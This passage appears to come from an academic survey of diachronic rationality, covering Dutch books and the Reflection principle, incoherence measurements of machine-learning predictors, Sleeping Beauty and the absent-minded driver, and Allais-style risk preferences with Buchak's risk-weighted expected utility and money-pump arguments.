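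Let D be the largest difference, for any event, between its current probability and its expected later probability. The most that the bookmaker can be sure of taking is

$$\frac{D}{1 + D}$$

of the bettor's initial wealth. The result assumes that she trades at prices she considers fair, and that her wealth always covers the largest possible payments on everything she has sold, without counting what she might receive on tickets she holds.

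The driver's present credence in A is 0.1 and her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so D is 0.4. The bookmaker sells her, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A is false. For 50 cents he buys from her a promise to pay him, during the party, whatever she then thinks such a ticket is worth. At the party he also buys such a ticket from her at that price. The two payments cancel, the tickets cancel, and she is 40 cents down. She may owe as much as a dollar at the party, so she must start with at least 1.40 dollars to have a dollar left after the first two trades. If she starts with that minimum, she loses 0.40/1.40 of her money, or about 29 percent.

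No other set of trades guarantees the bookmaker more. Since every trade is fair when she makes it, a sure loss L can come only from the gap between her present and expected later valuations. That gap is at most D times the spread of her payoffs. If her initial wealth is 1, the rule about covering her payments limits that spread to 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to the bound L ≤ D/(1 + D). Because D cannot exceed 1, the bookmaker can never be sure of taking more than half her initial wealth. Rescorla's objection has less force here, since anyone running the model can read its current probabilities.

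In their experiments, Reason and colleagues measured what they call the incoherence ratio rather than D, because their simulated updates do not give an unbiased estimate of D. They drew imaginary new data from a model's own predictions, updated the model, recorded how its prediction moved, and repeated this many times. In a coherent model, the movements average to zero. The ratio is the squared size of the average movement divided by the variance of the movements, so a value of 1 means systematic drift and scatter contribute equally.

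On eight standard datasets, models that update by exact conditioning had ratios indistinguishable from zero. CatBoost, a popular method built from decision trees, had a median of 0.90 on the regression datasets, and nearest-neighbour prediction had 0.47. BART, which is nominally Bayesian but relies on an imperfect sampling procedure, had a median of 0.71, whereas ordinary logistic regression was below 0.01. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. However, on all the classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least about ten times that of a less accurate but nearly coherent rival.

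They then let models choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas estimate how informative a new observation will be, and they agree when the model is coherent. Two of them differ only in whether they start from the model's current prediction or the average of its later predictions. Across 1,000 artificial problems, those two formulas led eight approximate models to different choices in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model, and the formula that uses the current prediction did worse on average. In a simpler experiment, a model using that formula chose worse data than random selection would have. The same model with the other formula did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating.

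Rankings of the available data tended to be more distorted when the ratio was higher, but the ratio did not predict how large the loss from a changed choice would be. That loss depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the neural networks had about the same ratio, but the formulas disagreed on 80 percent of the first network's decisions and 26 percent of the second's, and the loss per disagreement was nearly nine times as large for the first.

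## Sleeping Beauty and the road to Shangri-La: when you may forget or lose track of time

The drunken driver ends up with a credence that her evidence does not support. But a person who responds sensibly to all the evidence she has can also violate Reflection, if she has lost some of the evidence she once had. William Talbott gave an example in 1991. You are eating spaghetti for dinner and are practically certain of it. In a year you will have forgotten this meal, but you will still know that you eat spaghetti on about 10 percent of evenings, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 10 percent. Reflection therefore requires you to be only 10 percent confident now, even though the plate is in front of you.

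Briggs treats this case much like the drug LSQ. Qualified Reflection does not apply, because you expect to forget, and Distorted Reflection requires a negative correction. Your later credence will be about 90 percentage points too low, and adding those points back makes you practically certain again.

A bookmaker could charge you about a dollar for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if you eat spaghetti tonight, then buy it back next year for 10 cents, but he would have to remember what you ate. If he had to offer 10 cents for such a ticket a year after every dinner, whatever you had eaten, he would break even, gaining 90 cents on one evening in ten and losing 10 cents on each of the other nine.

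### The road to Shangri-La

In a case that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, the traveller may not lose any memories. Monks toss a fair coin and escort her to the city of Shangri-La by the mountain road if it lands heads and by the sea road if it lands tails. If she came by sea, they replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains when she arrives. She knows all of this. On the way she can see where she is, so her credence that she is taking the mountain road is either 1 or 0. On arrival she remembers mountains, but she would remember them whichever road she had taken. Her memories are therefore not evidence for either road, and her credence goes to 1/2 even though she has not misjudged her evidence at any point.

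Suppose a bookmaker travels with her. On the mountain road, he charges her 1 dollar for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if she went by the mountains. On the sea road, he charges her 1 dollar for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if she went by the sea. Both prices are fair because she is certain of her road. On arrival, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which is fair at her new credence of 1/2, so she loses 50 cents whichever road she took.

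This works only if she doesn't know his scheme. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, counts a set of bets as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them while fully informed about the arrangement. A traveller who knew the scheme could work out her road from the ticket he wanted to buy. Even a ticket in a sealed envelope would be worth a dollar to her, because under his scheme she always holds the winning one. If he has to make the same offer on arrival after both roads, say 50 cents for a mountain ticket, he gains 50 cents from mountain travellers and loses 50 cents to sea travellers. No other fair bets would do better, because bets she makes while on the road cannot gain or lose her anything, and a bet at even odds on arrival wins after one road what it loses after the other.

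Some philosophers deny that she should arrive with a credence of 1/2. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz imagines that a traveller on the mountain road can choose how her beliefs will change at the gate, and wants her later beliefs about the road to be as accurate as possible. She is confident that she is on the mountain road and expects no surprises, so Schwarz thinks she should plan to stay confident. His earlier post, *What if I went by the Sea?*, makes a similar point about a sea traveller whose memories change but whose beliefs don't. She knew she would have mountain memories either way, so she should disregard them and still believe that she came by the sea. If Schwarz is right, a traveller can satisfy Reflection after all.

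The same post describes guardians who also implant in a sea traveller, just before she enters, the belief that she came by the mountains. Both roads then lead to the same state of mind, and the traveller's best plan depends on when she makes it. Suppose she measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between her credence and the truth. If she arrives with credence 1/2 in the mountains, her inaccuracy is 0.25 on either road. If she arrives certain of the mountains, it is 0 on the mountain road and 1 on the sea road, which averages 0.5. Before the toss, she should therefore plan to arrive at 1/2, but once she sees the mountains she would rather arrive certain. Arntzenius's answer seems right for this version, because once she is inside, she is equally confident whichever road she took. Schwarz's answer is more attractive when a true belief survives the change of memories.

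### What Reflection needs

Halpern identifies two conditions that together guarantee van Fraassen's span form for someone who updates in the standard way. Both concern a person's *local state*, all the information she can access at a given moment.

- A situation is *synchronous* for her if she can never be in the same local state at two different times. She therefore always knows what time it is.
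- She has *perfect recall* if her local state always determines the sequence of different local states she has been through. Two histories that differed from her point of view can never leave her in the same state.

If both conditions hold, she can never return to a possibility she has ruled out, so the sets of evidence she might have at any later time form the partition that the averaging argument for Reflection requires.

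The spaghetti eater knows the date but lacks perfect recall. The traveller also lacks perfect recall, even if she came by the mountains and all her memories are genuine, because two different histories lead to the same state at the gate.

Losing track of time can cause trouble by itself, as in an example that Arntzenius credits to John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks, A and B, and B is an hour ahead of A. He knows that exactly one of them is right and thinks each is equally likely to be. His jailer has tossed a fair coin and will turn out the light at midnight if it landed heads. Suppose A is right. At 11:30 the clocks show 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is on. If B were right and the coin had landed heads, the cell would now be dark, so the light is some evidence for tails and the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/3. If B is right, the clocks show 10:30 and 11:30 at that time. He knows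 the light would be on however the coin landed, so his credence is still 1/2. His expected credence at 11:30 is therefore 5/12, although his credence at the start of the evening is 1/2.

Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust the later beliefs he can identify, and he cannot identify his 11:30 beliefs because he won't know when it is 11:30. He can identify the beliefs he will have when clock A *shows* 11:30. There is a 3/4 chance that the light will be on then, in which case his credence in heads will be 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that it will be off, in which case his credence will be 1. The average weighted by these chances is 1/2, as Reflection requires.

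### Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty's problem is harder, because people disagree about what she should believe. On Sunday some researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

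*Thirders*, who follow the philosopher Adam Elga, answer 1/3. Beauty might be in any of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think one day more likely than the other. If she learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. So all three situations are equally likely, and only one involves heads.

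*Halfers*, who follow David Lewis, answer 1/2. That was Beauty's credence on Sunday, and she has learned nothing relevant since, because she always knew that she would wake. Lewis accepted that she should become 2/3 confident of heads on learning that it was Monday, which seems odd if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Briggs formulates a halfer rule that avoids this consequence by basing Beauty's credence in heads only on what she knows about the world as a whole. Learning that it is Monday doesn't rule out either result of the toss, so her credence stays at 1/2.

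The thirder clearly violates Reflection. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that it will be 1/3 when she wakes on Monday. So she violates even the span form, and also Halpern's probabilistic version of the sure-thing principle. Halpern shows that the change in credence can be much larger. Suppose heads has a 99 percent chance, but the researchers wake her 9,900 times if the coin lands tails. On Sunday she is nearly certain of heads, but by thirder reasoning she wakes up 99 percent confident of tails.

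Halpern argues that Beauty's main problem is losing track of time. If we leave her hours of sleep out of the description, she has perfect recall by his definition, which ignores immediate repetitions of the same state. On that description, Reflection holds for halfers and fails for thirders.

### Betting against Beauty

Given all this, one would expect a bookmaker to exploit thirders. But the best-known Dutch book in this debate, by Christopher Hitchcock, exploits halfers.

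| | Heads, one waking | Tails, two wakings |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket, costs $15 and pays $30 if tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Ticket at each waking, costs $10 and pays $20 if heads | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

All the tickets seem fairly priced if Beauty's credence in heads is always 1/2. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than she does. Hitchcock has him take the same drug and sleep on the same schedule, so he offers the same ticket every time they wake.

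However, Arntzenius pointed out that a halfer will not necessarily buy the waking tickets. Briggs shows in detail that whether she buys them depends on her decision theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the news would be that she had performed it. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by its effects, holding fixed what the act can't influence. Beauty's situation is the same at each waking, so Briggs assumes that she is certain she will choose the same way both times.

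A halfer who follows EDT takes her acceptance as a sign that, after tails, she also accepts on the other day. Accepting therefore means a half chance of winning 10 dollars and a half chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 5 dollars, so she refuses. A halfer who follows CDT treats her choice on the other day as fixed. Accepting now adds a half chance of winning 10 dollars and a half chance of losing 10, so a tiny bonus makes her accept. She accepts at every waking and loses 5 dollars overall.

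Briggs then constructs a book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty makes a bet that wins 15 dollars on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking she is offered a bet that loses 20 dollars on heads and wins 5 on tails. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 dollars either way, since she gets 15 − 20 dollars on heads and −15 + 5 + 5 dollars on tails. The next table gives the value of accepting one of the waking bets.

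| Beauty's view | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 0 | −$7.50 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$5 | −$5 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Thirder, EDT | −$10 | 0 |

Since Beauty pays or collects twice after tails, she should give tails twice the weight of heads when she bets. A thirder who follows CDT does this through her credences, and a halfer who follows EDT does it through the stakes. A halfer who follows CDT gives the two results equal weight. A thirder who follows EDT doubles the weight of tails in both ways, so she gives it four times the weight of heads. Briggs proves that, under some background assumptions, no Dutch book works against thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT.

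A thirder can violate Reflection without becoming exploitable. The usual Dutch book would require the bookmaker to sell her just one late bet, at odds that match her credence on waking. Suppose she bets 15 dollars on heads on Sunday, and the late bet loses 20 dollars on heads and wins 10 on tails. If he offers the late bet at every waking, she makes −15 + 10 + 10 = 5 dollars on tails. If he offers it only on Monday, a fully informed Beauty knows what day it is as soon as he appears, returns to a credence of 1/2, and refuses. Halpern avoids this problem by letting her accept the bet at both wakings but settling it only once. This exploits a thirder who follows EDT, but one who follows CDT and expects to accept at the other waking too will refuse, because accepting now would make a difference only if the coin landed heads.

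Zhang's *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty. Zhang's first reason is that CDT normally applies when the relevant facts are already settled, but on Monday Beauty has not yet made her Tuesday choice. This is not a strong objection, because CDT holds fixed whatever an act cannot influence, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's.

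Zhang also argues that a halfer who follows CDT can avoid the loss. She can foresee that she will accept the waking bets, and she expects to lose by them, so she should refuse to take part in the experiment. This is Levi and Maher's reply to the earlier Dutch books, and it has a similar weakness. She can protect herself by staying away, but if she wakes up in the experiment anyway, she still buys the tickets.

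Finally, Zhang imagines that Beauty wakes 100 times after tails, so each bet she accepts adds to her loss. A halfer who follows EDT has clear reason to refuse them all, and so does a thirder who follows CDT, since her credence in heads would be only 1/101. The example counts against combining CDT with the halfer answer, a combination Briggs already rejects, but gives no reason to prefer EDT with 1/2 to CDT with 1/3.

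### The absent-minded driver

Beauty makes a bad plan if she accepts every bet in one of these books. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a man who makes a good plan and then reasons himself out of it. He is driving home at night on a motorway with two exits that look the same to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

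He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but he can leave his choice to chance. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 60 percent of his arrivals are at the first. He uses that as his credence that he is there now, much as a thirder would, and considers changing his probability of continuing to q. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip lies ahead and is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, which averages 4 − 3q. He therefore wants to maximize

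$$0.6(4q - 3q^2) + 0.4(4 - 3q).$$

The best value is q = 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8, whereas keeping to 2/3 appears to be worth only 1.6. But if he always continues with probability 1/3, his trips are worth 1 on average, which is less than 4/3. (If he also lets his credence about where he is vary with q, he arrives at about 0.53, which still departs from the plan.)

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry objected that this calculation treats the driver as choosing for both exits at once. He controls only what he does at the exit he has reached, so he should hold his behaviour at the other one fixed at 2/3. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2 on average and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing gives him 3 less than exiting. The probabilities that he is at the first and second exits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected gain from continuing, 0.6 × 2, equals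 the expected loss, 0.4 × 3, and he has no reason to change his plan. The two are equal only when the planned probability of continuing is 2/3.

One can defend the original calculation on the grounds that the exits are indistinguishable to him, so any argument that changes his mind at one will also change it at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry can accept this as a prediction and still deny that his choice here causes his choice there. This is the disagreement between EDT and CDT again, and his credences matter in the same way as Beauty's. If he reasons like a halfer, he learns nothing about how the trip will go by arriving at an exit, because every trip reaches at least one. With EDT he therefore evaluates q by the original planning formula and keeps to 2/3. With CDT he splits his credence in trips that reach both exits equally between the two, so he is 2/3 confident that he is at the first.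 He then seems to gain 4/3 and lose only 1 by continuing, so he decides always to continue, which is again worth 1 on average.

A driver with a good memory would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. The absent-minded driver can't expect more than 4/3, however well he reasons, and that shortfall is a misfortune, like the traveller's uncertainty at the gate. Briggs allows that there may be something wrong with *getting* into such a situation, and the spaghetti eater could have kept a diary, but nobody can blame a person for not using information that is gone. The further drop from 4/3 to 1 is harder to excuse, because the driver knew the better plan before he set out and could have followed it without remembering anything else. The 5 dollars that Beauty loses on Hitchcock's or Briggs's bets are also harder to excuse, since she could have refused every waking bet without knowing what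 day it was.

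## Allais's choices taken in two stages: when certainty carries extra weight

The traveller and the absent-minded driver become inconsistent over time because they lose information. But a person who forgets nothing, always knows what time it is and conditionalizes on whatever she learns can still abandon her plan if certainty matters to her in a way that violates P2. The French economist Maurice Allais described such preferences in 1953. In his example, a person chooses between L1 and L2 and, separately, between L3 and L4. A draw from 100 numbered tickets determines what each option pays.

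| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| L4 | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

Many people choose L1 and L4. They don't want to risk a guaranteed million, even for a 10 percent chance of five million. In the second pair they will probably get nothing either way, and an 11 percent chance feels much like a 10 percent chance, so they choose the larger prize.

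P2 forbids this combination. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. The pairs differ only in what that shared payoff is. So nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, however much or little the extra millions mean to her. The expected utility of L1 minus that of L2 is

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) - 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) - 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the expected utility of L3 minus that of L4 is exactly the same.

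Savage made the common choices when he first saw the example. He reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he then laid the gambles out as a lottery with numbered tickets, saw that only tickets 1 to 11 mattered in either pair, and changed his mind about L3 and L4. He regarded this as correcting an error, but Allais thought the original choices were not mistaken.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

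Economists have designed many theories to accommodate choices like these, and *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer 2000) put the number well into double figures. Most aim to describe what people do, but Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends one as an account of what rational people may do. In expected utility theory, a person's preferences depend on her utilities and her credences. Buchak adds a third attitude, which is how much weight the person gives to worse possibilities relative to better ones.

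To find the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of a gamble, we list its outcomes from worst to best. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With three outcomes,

$$REU = u(x_1) + r(P_2)\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)] + r(P_3)\,[u(x_3) - u(x_2)],$$

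where P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better and P₃ is the chance of getting x₃. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Briggs and Buchak discuss a character called Rhoda, whose function is r(p) = p². An even chance of an improvement therefore gets a weight of only a quarter. Suppose her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Option | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Rhoda's REU |
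|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 99% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| L3 | 11% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Allais's subjects do. In both pairs, the riskier option gives her a 10 percent chance of the larger prize, which adds 0.01 to its value, but lowers her chance of getting at least a million by one percentage point. That drop subtracts 0.0199 when it is from 100 to 99 percent, but only 0.0021 when it is from 11 to 10 percent.

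The common choices may be consistent with expected utility for some people. If they would never forgive themselves for turning down a sure million and ending up with nothing, that outcome is worse for them than ordinary nothing. Ticket 1 then has different outcomes in L2 and L4, so P2 does not apply. Rhoda's preferences, however, come from how she weighs risks, not from an expectation of regret.

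Richard Pettigrew has proposed a redescription that would cover Rhoda as well. He assigns utilities to outcomes *as results of a particular gamble*, dividing what each outcome contributes to the gamble's REU by its probability. In L2, $1 million contributes 0.9701 and has probability 0.89, so its new utility is 1.09. The new utility of $5 million is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The ordinary expected utility of L2 now equals its REU, 0.9901, but $5 million is worth less than $1 million. Buchak also objects that adding the same constant to all of Rhoda's original utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but can reorder the new utilities. If we add 10 to each, getting nothing becomes the best outcome of L2, with a new utility of 19.9, compared with 11.99 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. Such numbers can reproduce her choices, but they don't seem to measure anything else.

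### How staging the choice changes it

Now suppose the first choice takes place in two stages. Someone draws a ticket and tells Rhoda only whether it is one of tickets 1 to 11. If it isn't, she gets $1 million. If it is, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

Planning to take the sure million amounts to L1, and planning to gamble amounts to L2. So before the draw Rhoda prefers the first plan, by 1 to 0.9901. But if she learns that the ticket is low, the gamble has an REU of

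$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 \times 2 \approx 1.65,$$

compared with 1 for the sure million. She now wants to gamble.

Her credences satisfy Reflection. Her credence that L2 would pay $5 million starts at 10 percent and will move to either 91 percent or 0, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 10 percent. Her preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because she now thinks L2 is worse than L1, even though she will think it better if she learns the ticket is low and exactly as good if she learns it is high. Adding a bonus to L2, worth 0.005 to her whatever happens, makes the reversal strict. She will then prefer L2 with the bonus to L1 whichever message she gets, but in advance it is worth only 0.9951 to her, which is less than L1.

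She has no single preference "given a low ticket" to carry forward, so one cannot ask whether she also breaks the updating condition. She favours the safe option on the low tickets if the other tickets pay a million, but the gamble if the others pay nothing. P2 normally guarantees that these two preferences agree.

If Rhoda is naive, she plans to take the million but then gambles. A dealer can exploit this to leave her with less money than if she had kept L2, whichever ticket is drawn. Suppose she holds L2 and pays a small fee to exchange it for L1. If the ticket is high, she receives a million, as she would have under L2, but has lost the fee. If it is low, she pays another fee to exchange the sure million for the gamble, which L2 would have given her anyway.

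If she is sophisticated, she foresees the second exchange and refuses the first, but she still has to protect herself from her later preference. She would sacrifice as much as 0.0099 units of utility to be bound to take the million, which is $9,900 if her utility rises evenly between nothing and $1 million. Alternatively, she can insist on choosing between L1 and L2 before she hears anything about the ticket. She would do so even if somebody offered her the bonus for listening first, because listening leads to L2 with the bonus.

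If she is resolute, she listens, collects the bonus and takes the million as planned. But when she makes that choice, she gives up an option worth 1.65 to her for one worth 1.

| Rhoda's way of choosing | Listens and takes the bonus? | What she does if the ticket is low | What she gets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Gambles | L2 plus bonus |
| Sophisticated | No | Has already chosen L1 | L1 |
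| Resolute | Yes | Takes the million | L1 plus bonus |

### The value of free information

It seems strange to turn down information that someone is offering to pay you to accept. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person who maximizes expected utility never has reason to do so. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, explains the theorem with a horse race. You can bet on horse A, bet on horse B, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. You think the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents and you decline. But A has a 75 percent chance of winning if it rains, B has a 75 percent chance if it is sunny, and you can hear an accurate weather forecast before you decide. If you listen and bet on the likelier horse, you expect to gain 25 cents.

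In general, if the possible pieces of information form a partition,

$$\sum_E Cr(E)\,\max_f EU(f \mid E) \;\geq\; \max_f EU(f).$$

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. To prove the inequality, let f* be the act that is best now. Whatever you learn, the best act at that point is at least as good as f*. So the average on the left is at least as large as the average of EU(f* | E), which is EU(f*). The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever you learn. The patient in the earlier example gained 4.5 units from her test because it let her take the pills only if the result was positive.

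The last step of the proof fails for Rhoda. Her best option has a value of 1.65 after a low ticket and 1 after a high one. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is about 1.07, which is more than the value of L1. But she values the plan at 0.9901 rather than at that average, because the plan is the same gamble as L2.

Good's theorem has several other assumptions. The information must be true, and getting it must not change which acts are available or their utilities. The acts must not affect the relevant facts or be evidence about them. Neth concentrates on a less obvious assumption, which is that you are *certain* that you will conditionalize, and not just that you will in fact do so.

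In the horse race, suppose you think there is a chance q that you will get confused and react to the forecast backwards. If you do, you have only a 25 percent chance of winning your bet and lose $1.25 on average. Listening is therefore worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars, which is negative if q is more than one in six. A person who maximizes expected utility should then refuse to listen, even if she would in fact have reacted perfectly. Similarly, Neth prefers to grade papers without knowing the students' names, because a student's good grade on the last paper might influence the next grade too much.

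Several authors have used Good's theorem to argue against rivals of expected utility theory. They assume that a rational person never rejects free information, and point out that people like Rhoda sometimes will. Neth replies that under ordinary expected utility theory, people who doubt themselves should sometimes reject free information too, so permitting this cannot be enough to refute a theory. He is right, but the argument can be narrowed to people who don't doubt themselves. Even if Rhoda were certain that she would conditionalize, she would still refuse the information, because she expects to judge the evidence correctly and then make a choice that she now opposes. Buchak has acknowledged that this aversion to information is a serious drawback of her theory.

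### From decision trees to the sure-thing principle

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Peter Hammond turns the problem with staged choices into a general argument for expected utility. He considers what a person would do in every possible decision tree and imposes two requirements.

- *Separability*: at each point in a tree, she chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
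- *Independence of structure*: which consequences she chooses depends on which ones are available, and not on how the tree arranges them.

Suppose we split each of Allais's choices into two stages, so that Rhoda first learns whether the ticket is low. If it is, she faces the same choice in both trees, between a sure million and the gamble. By separability, she chooses the same option in both. If she takes the million, her choices amount to L1 and L3, and if she gambles, they amount to L2 and L4. By independence of structure, she must make the same choices when there is only one stage, so she cannot choose both L1 and L4. The argument works for any two pairs of acts that differ only in the payoffs shared within each pair, so it supports P2 in general.

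The argument's weak point is independence of structure. A sophisticated Rhoda gets L1 if she chooses in one stage and L2 if she has to choose in two, but a defender could say that this difference is to be expected, because staging the choice takes away her power to settle it in advance. Hammond later based the argument on avoiding regrettable consequences and derived a similar set of conditions, including a form of the sure-thing principle.

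A money pump is meant to show that the difference is a real defect. It is a series of trades in which a person pays for something she could have kept for free. The dealer's scheme against the naive Rhoda is one example, but a person with foresight can avoid it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a version that works against sophisticated choosers. In this version, Rhoda knows the whole scheme from the start.

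She begins with a ticket that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. She prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2. After the toss but before the draw, a dealer will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $2, and she will accept in either case. Before the toss, however, she can see that she has a 50 percent chance of $1 million, a 5 percent chance of $5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, whether or not she makes these trades. She now expects to waste $2, so if the dealer offers to cancel the later trades for $1, she pays. Whatever happens, she ends up with her original ticket and $1 less, although she could have kept the ticket and the dollar by refusing every offer.

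Gustafsson's argument requires that Rhoda can predict her later choices, that she is willing to pay at least a little for what she prefers, and that she prefers not to lose money when all her chances stay the same. Buchak accepts a stronger version of the last requirement. The argument also assumes separability, since Rhoda would refuse the late trades if she could act on her earlier plan. A similar money pump works against people who violate P2 because they dislike unknown odds.

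Briggs makes a related objection using the bonus for listening. A sophisticated Rhoda refuses the bonus and ends up with plain L1. But she could have accepted it, waited for the message and then taken the sure million, which would have given her L1 plus the bonus, a better result on every ticket. Since she was able to take each of these steps, Briggs concludes that her chosen strategy is dominated by another available one.

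Briggs also points out a more practical disadvantage of violating P2. A person who obeys P2 can divide a complicated decision into parts and solve each separately, as the patient did when she considered her two possible test results one at a time. Rhoda cannot do this in general, because how much one part of an act contributes to its value depends on the payoffs of the other parts.

### Risks already borne

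The economist Mark Machina defended people like Rhoda in 1989 by rejecting separability. He thought that a risk someone has borne can properly matter to her later preferences, even after she has come through it. If Rhoda learns that the ticket is low, she should keep counting the million she would have received on the other 89 tickets. She then ranks her options as she ranked the plans, so she still prefers the sure million to the gamble. On Machina's view, Rhoda does not need to be bound to her plan, never refuses free information and is safe from Gustafsson's dealer.

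In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her two children, named Abigail and Benjamin in Gustafsson's telling. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. Abigail wins the toss. If only the future mattered, the mother would now want to toss again, since she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to a particular child. But she reasonably thinks Benjamin has had his chance.

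Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat that Abigail gets by a fair toss is a different outcome from one she gets by favouritism. Once we describe the outcomes fully, the mother satisfies separability. This seems right, but it is difficult to find a comparable difference in Allais's case. Bitterness at ending up with nothing when a sure million was available would be as much a reason to take the million in one pair as in the other, because the staged versions of both offer a sure million once the ticket turns out to be low. Machina needs Rhoda to take the million in the first pair and gamble in the second, just because of what would have happened on tickets that nobody drew. She can have that preference, but the example of the mother doesn't make it look more reasonable.

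### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, also rejected separability, but for a different reason. On his view, the plan Rhoda has adopted matters, rather than the closed branch of the tree itself. A person who can carry out plans does better by her own standards than one who cannot. Resolute Rhoda gets L1 with the bonus, while sophisticated Rhoda gets L1 without it and naive Rhoda gets L2. If rationality is supposed to help people achieve their ends, it would be odd for it to require deliberation that foreseeably leaves them worse off.

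Gustafsson thinks this defence stops seeming plausible once someone explains how resolute choice works. Suppose Rhoda still prefers to gamble when the ticket is low, but takes the million anyway. She is then acting against her all-things-considered preference. The plan served her ends when she adopted it and the alternative was L2, but it no longer does, because the alternative is now a gamble that she values at 1.65.

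Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants to gamble. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her original preferences to be safe, this supports the charge that they were irrational. Changing her preferences would also be an extra option in the tree, and it could be given a price. A similar reply applies to the suggestion that adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it. The plan would then bind her like Ulysses' ropes, and she would not be in the original situation, in which she can still gamble.

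Or Rhoda may care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks it belongs among the things she cares about, so the description of the outcomes should include it. He then asks why she should care. Having decided to do something is not by itself a reason to do it, and the opportunities she gave up along the way are sunk costs. Under a more modest rule, she would keep to a plan unless she preferred not to, but this does not help, because she does prefer not to.

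Gustafsson's crucial objection is to acting against preference, since that is the most straightforward way to be resolute. The objection assumes that a choice is rational only if it fits the agent's preferences at that moment, considered apart from her plan, and McClennen denies something close to this. Gustafsson can fairly reply that Rhoda's reason for the plan was a comparison between L1 and L2 as wholes, and that she no longer has a choice between them. But a resolute chooser could say the same about a promise whose benefits she has already received. Many people think she should still keep the promise, and not only because breaking it would harm someone else. The disagreement is therefore about whether the standards of practical rationality apply to single choices or to whole courses of action.

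### Buchak on what is available

Buchak leaves this disagreement open and argues that Rhoda is rational on either view. If a person is a series of momentary selves, each of which chooses for itself, then sophisticated choice makes sense. Today's Rhoda can influence tomorrow's Rhoda through rewards, penalties or physical restraint, much as she can influence other people, but she cannot make tomorrow's choice for her. On this view, L1 plus the bonus was never available. Today's Rhoda could only decide whether to listen, and she knew what would follow if she did. If a person is a single agent who extends through time and can choose whole courses of action, then L1 plus the bonus is available, and Rhoda will get it by being resolute, as she should be.

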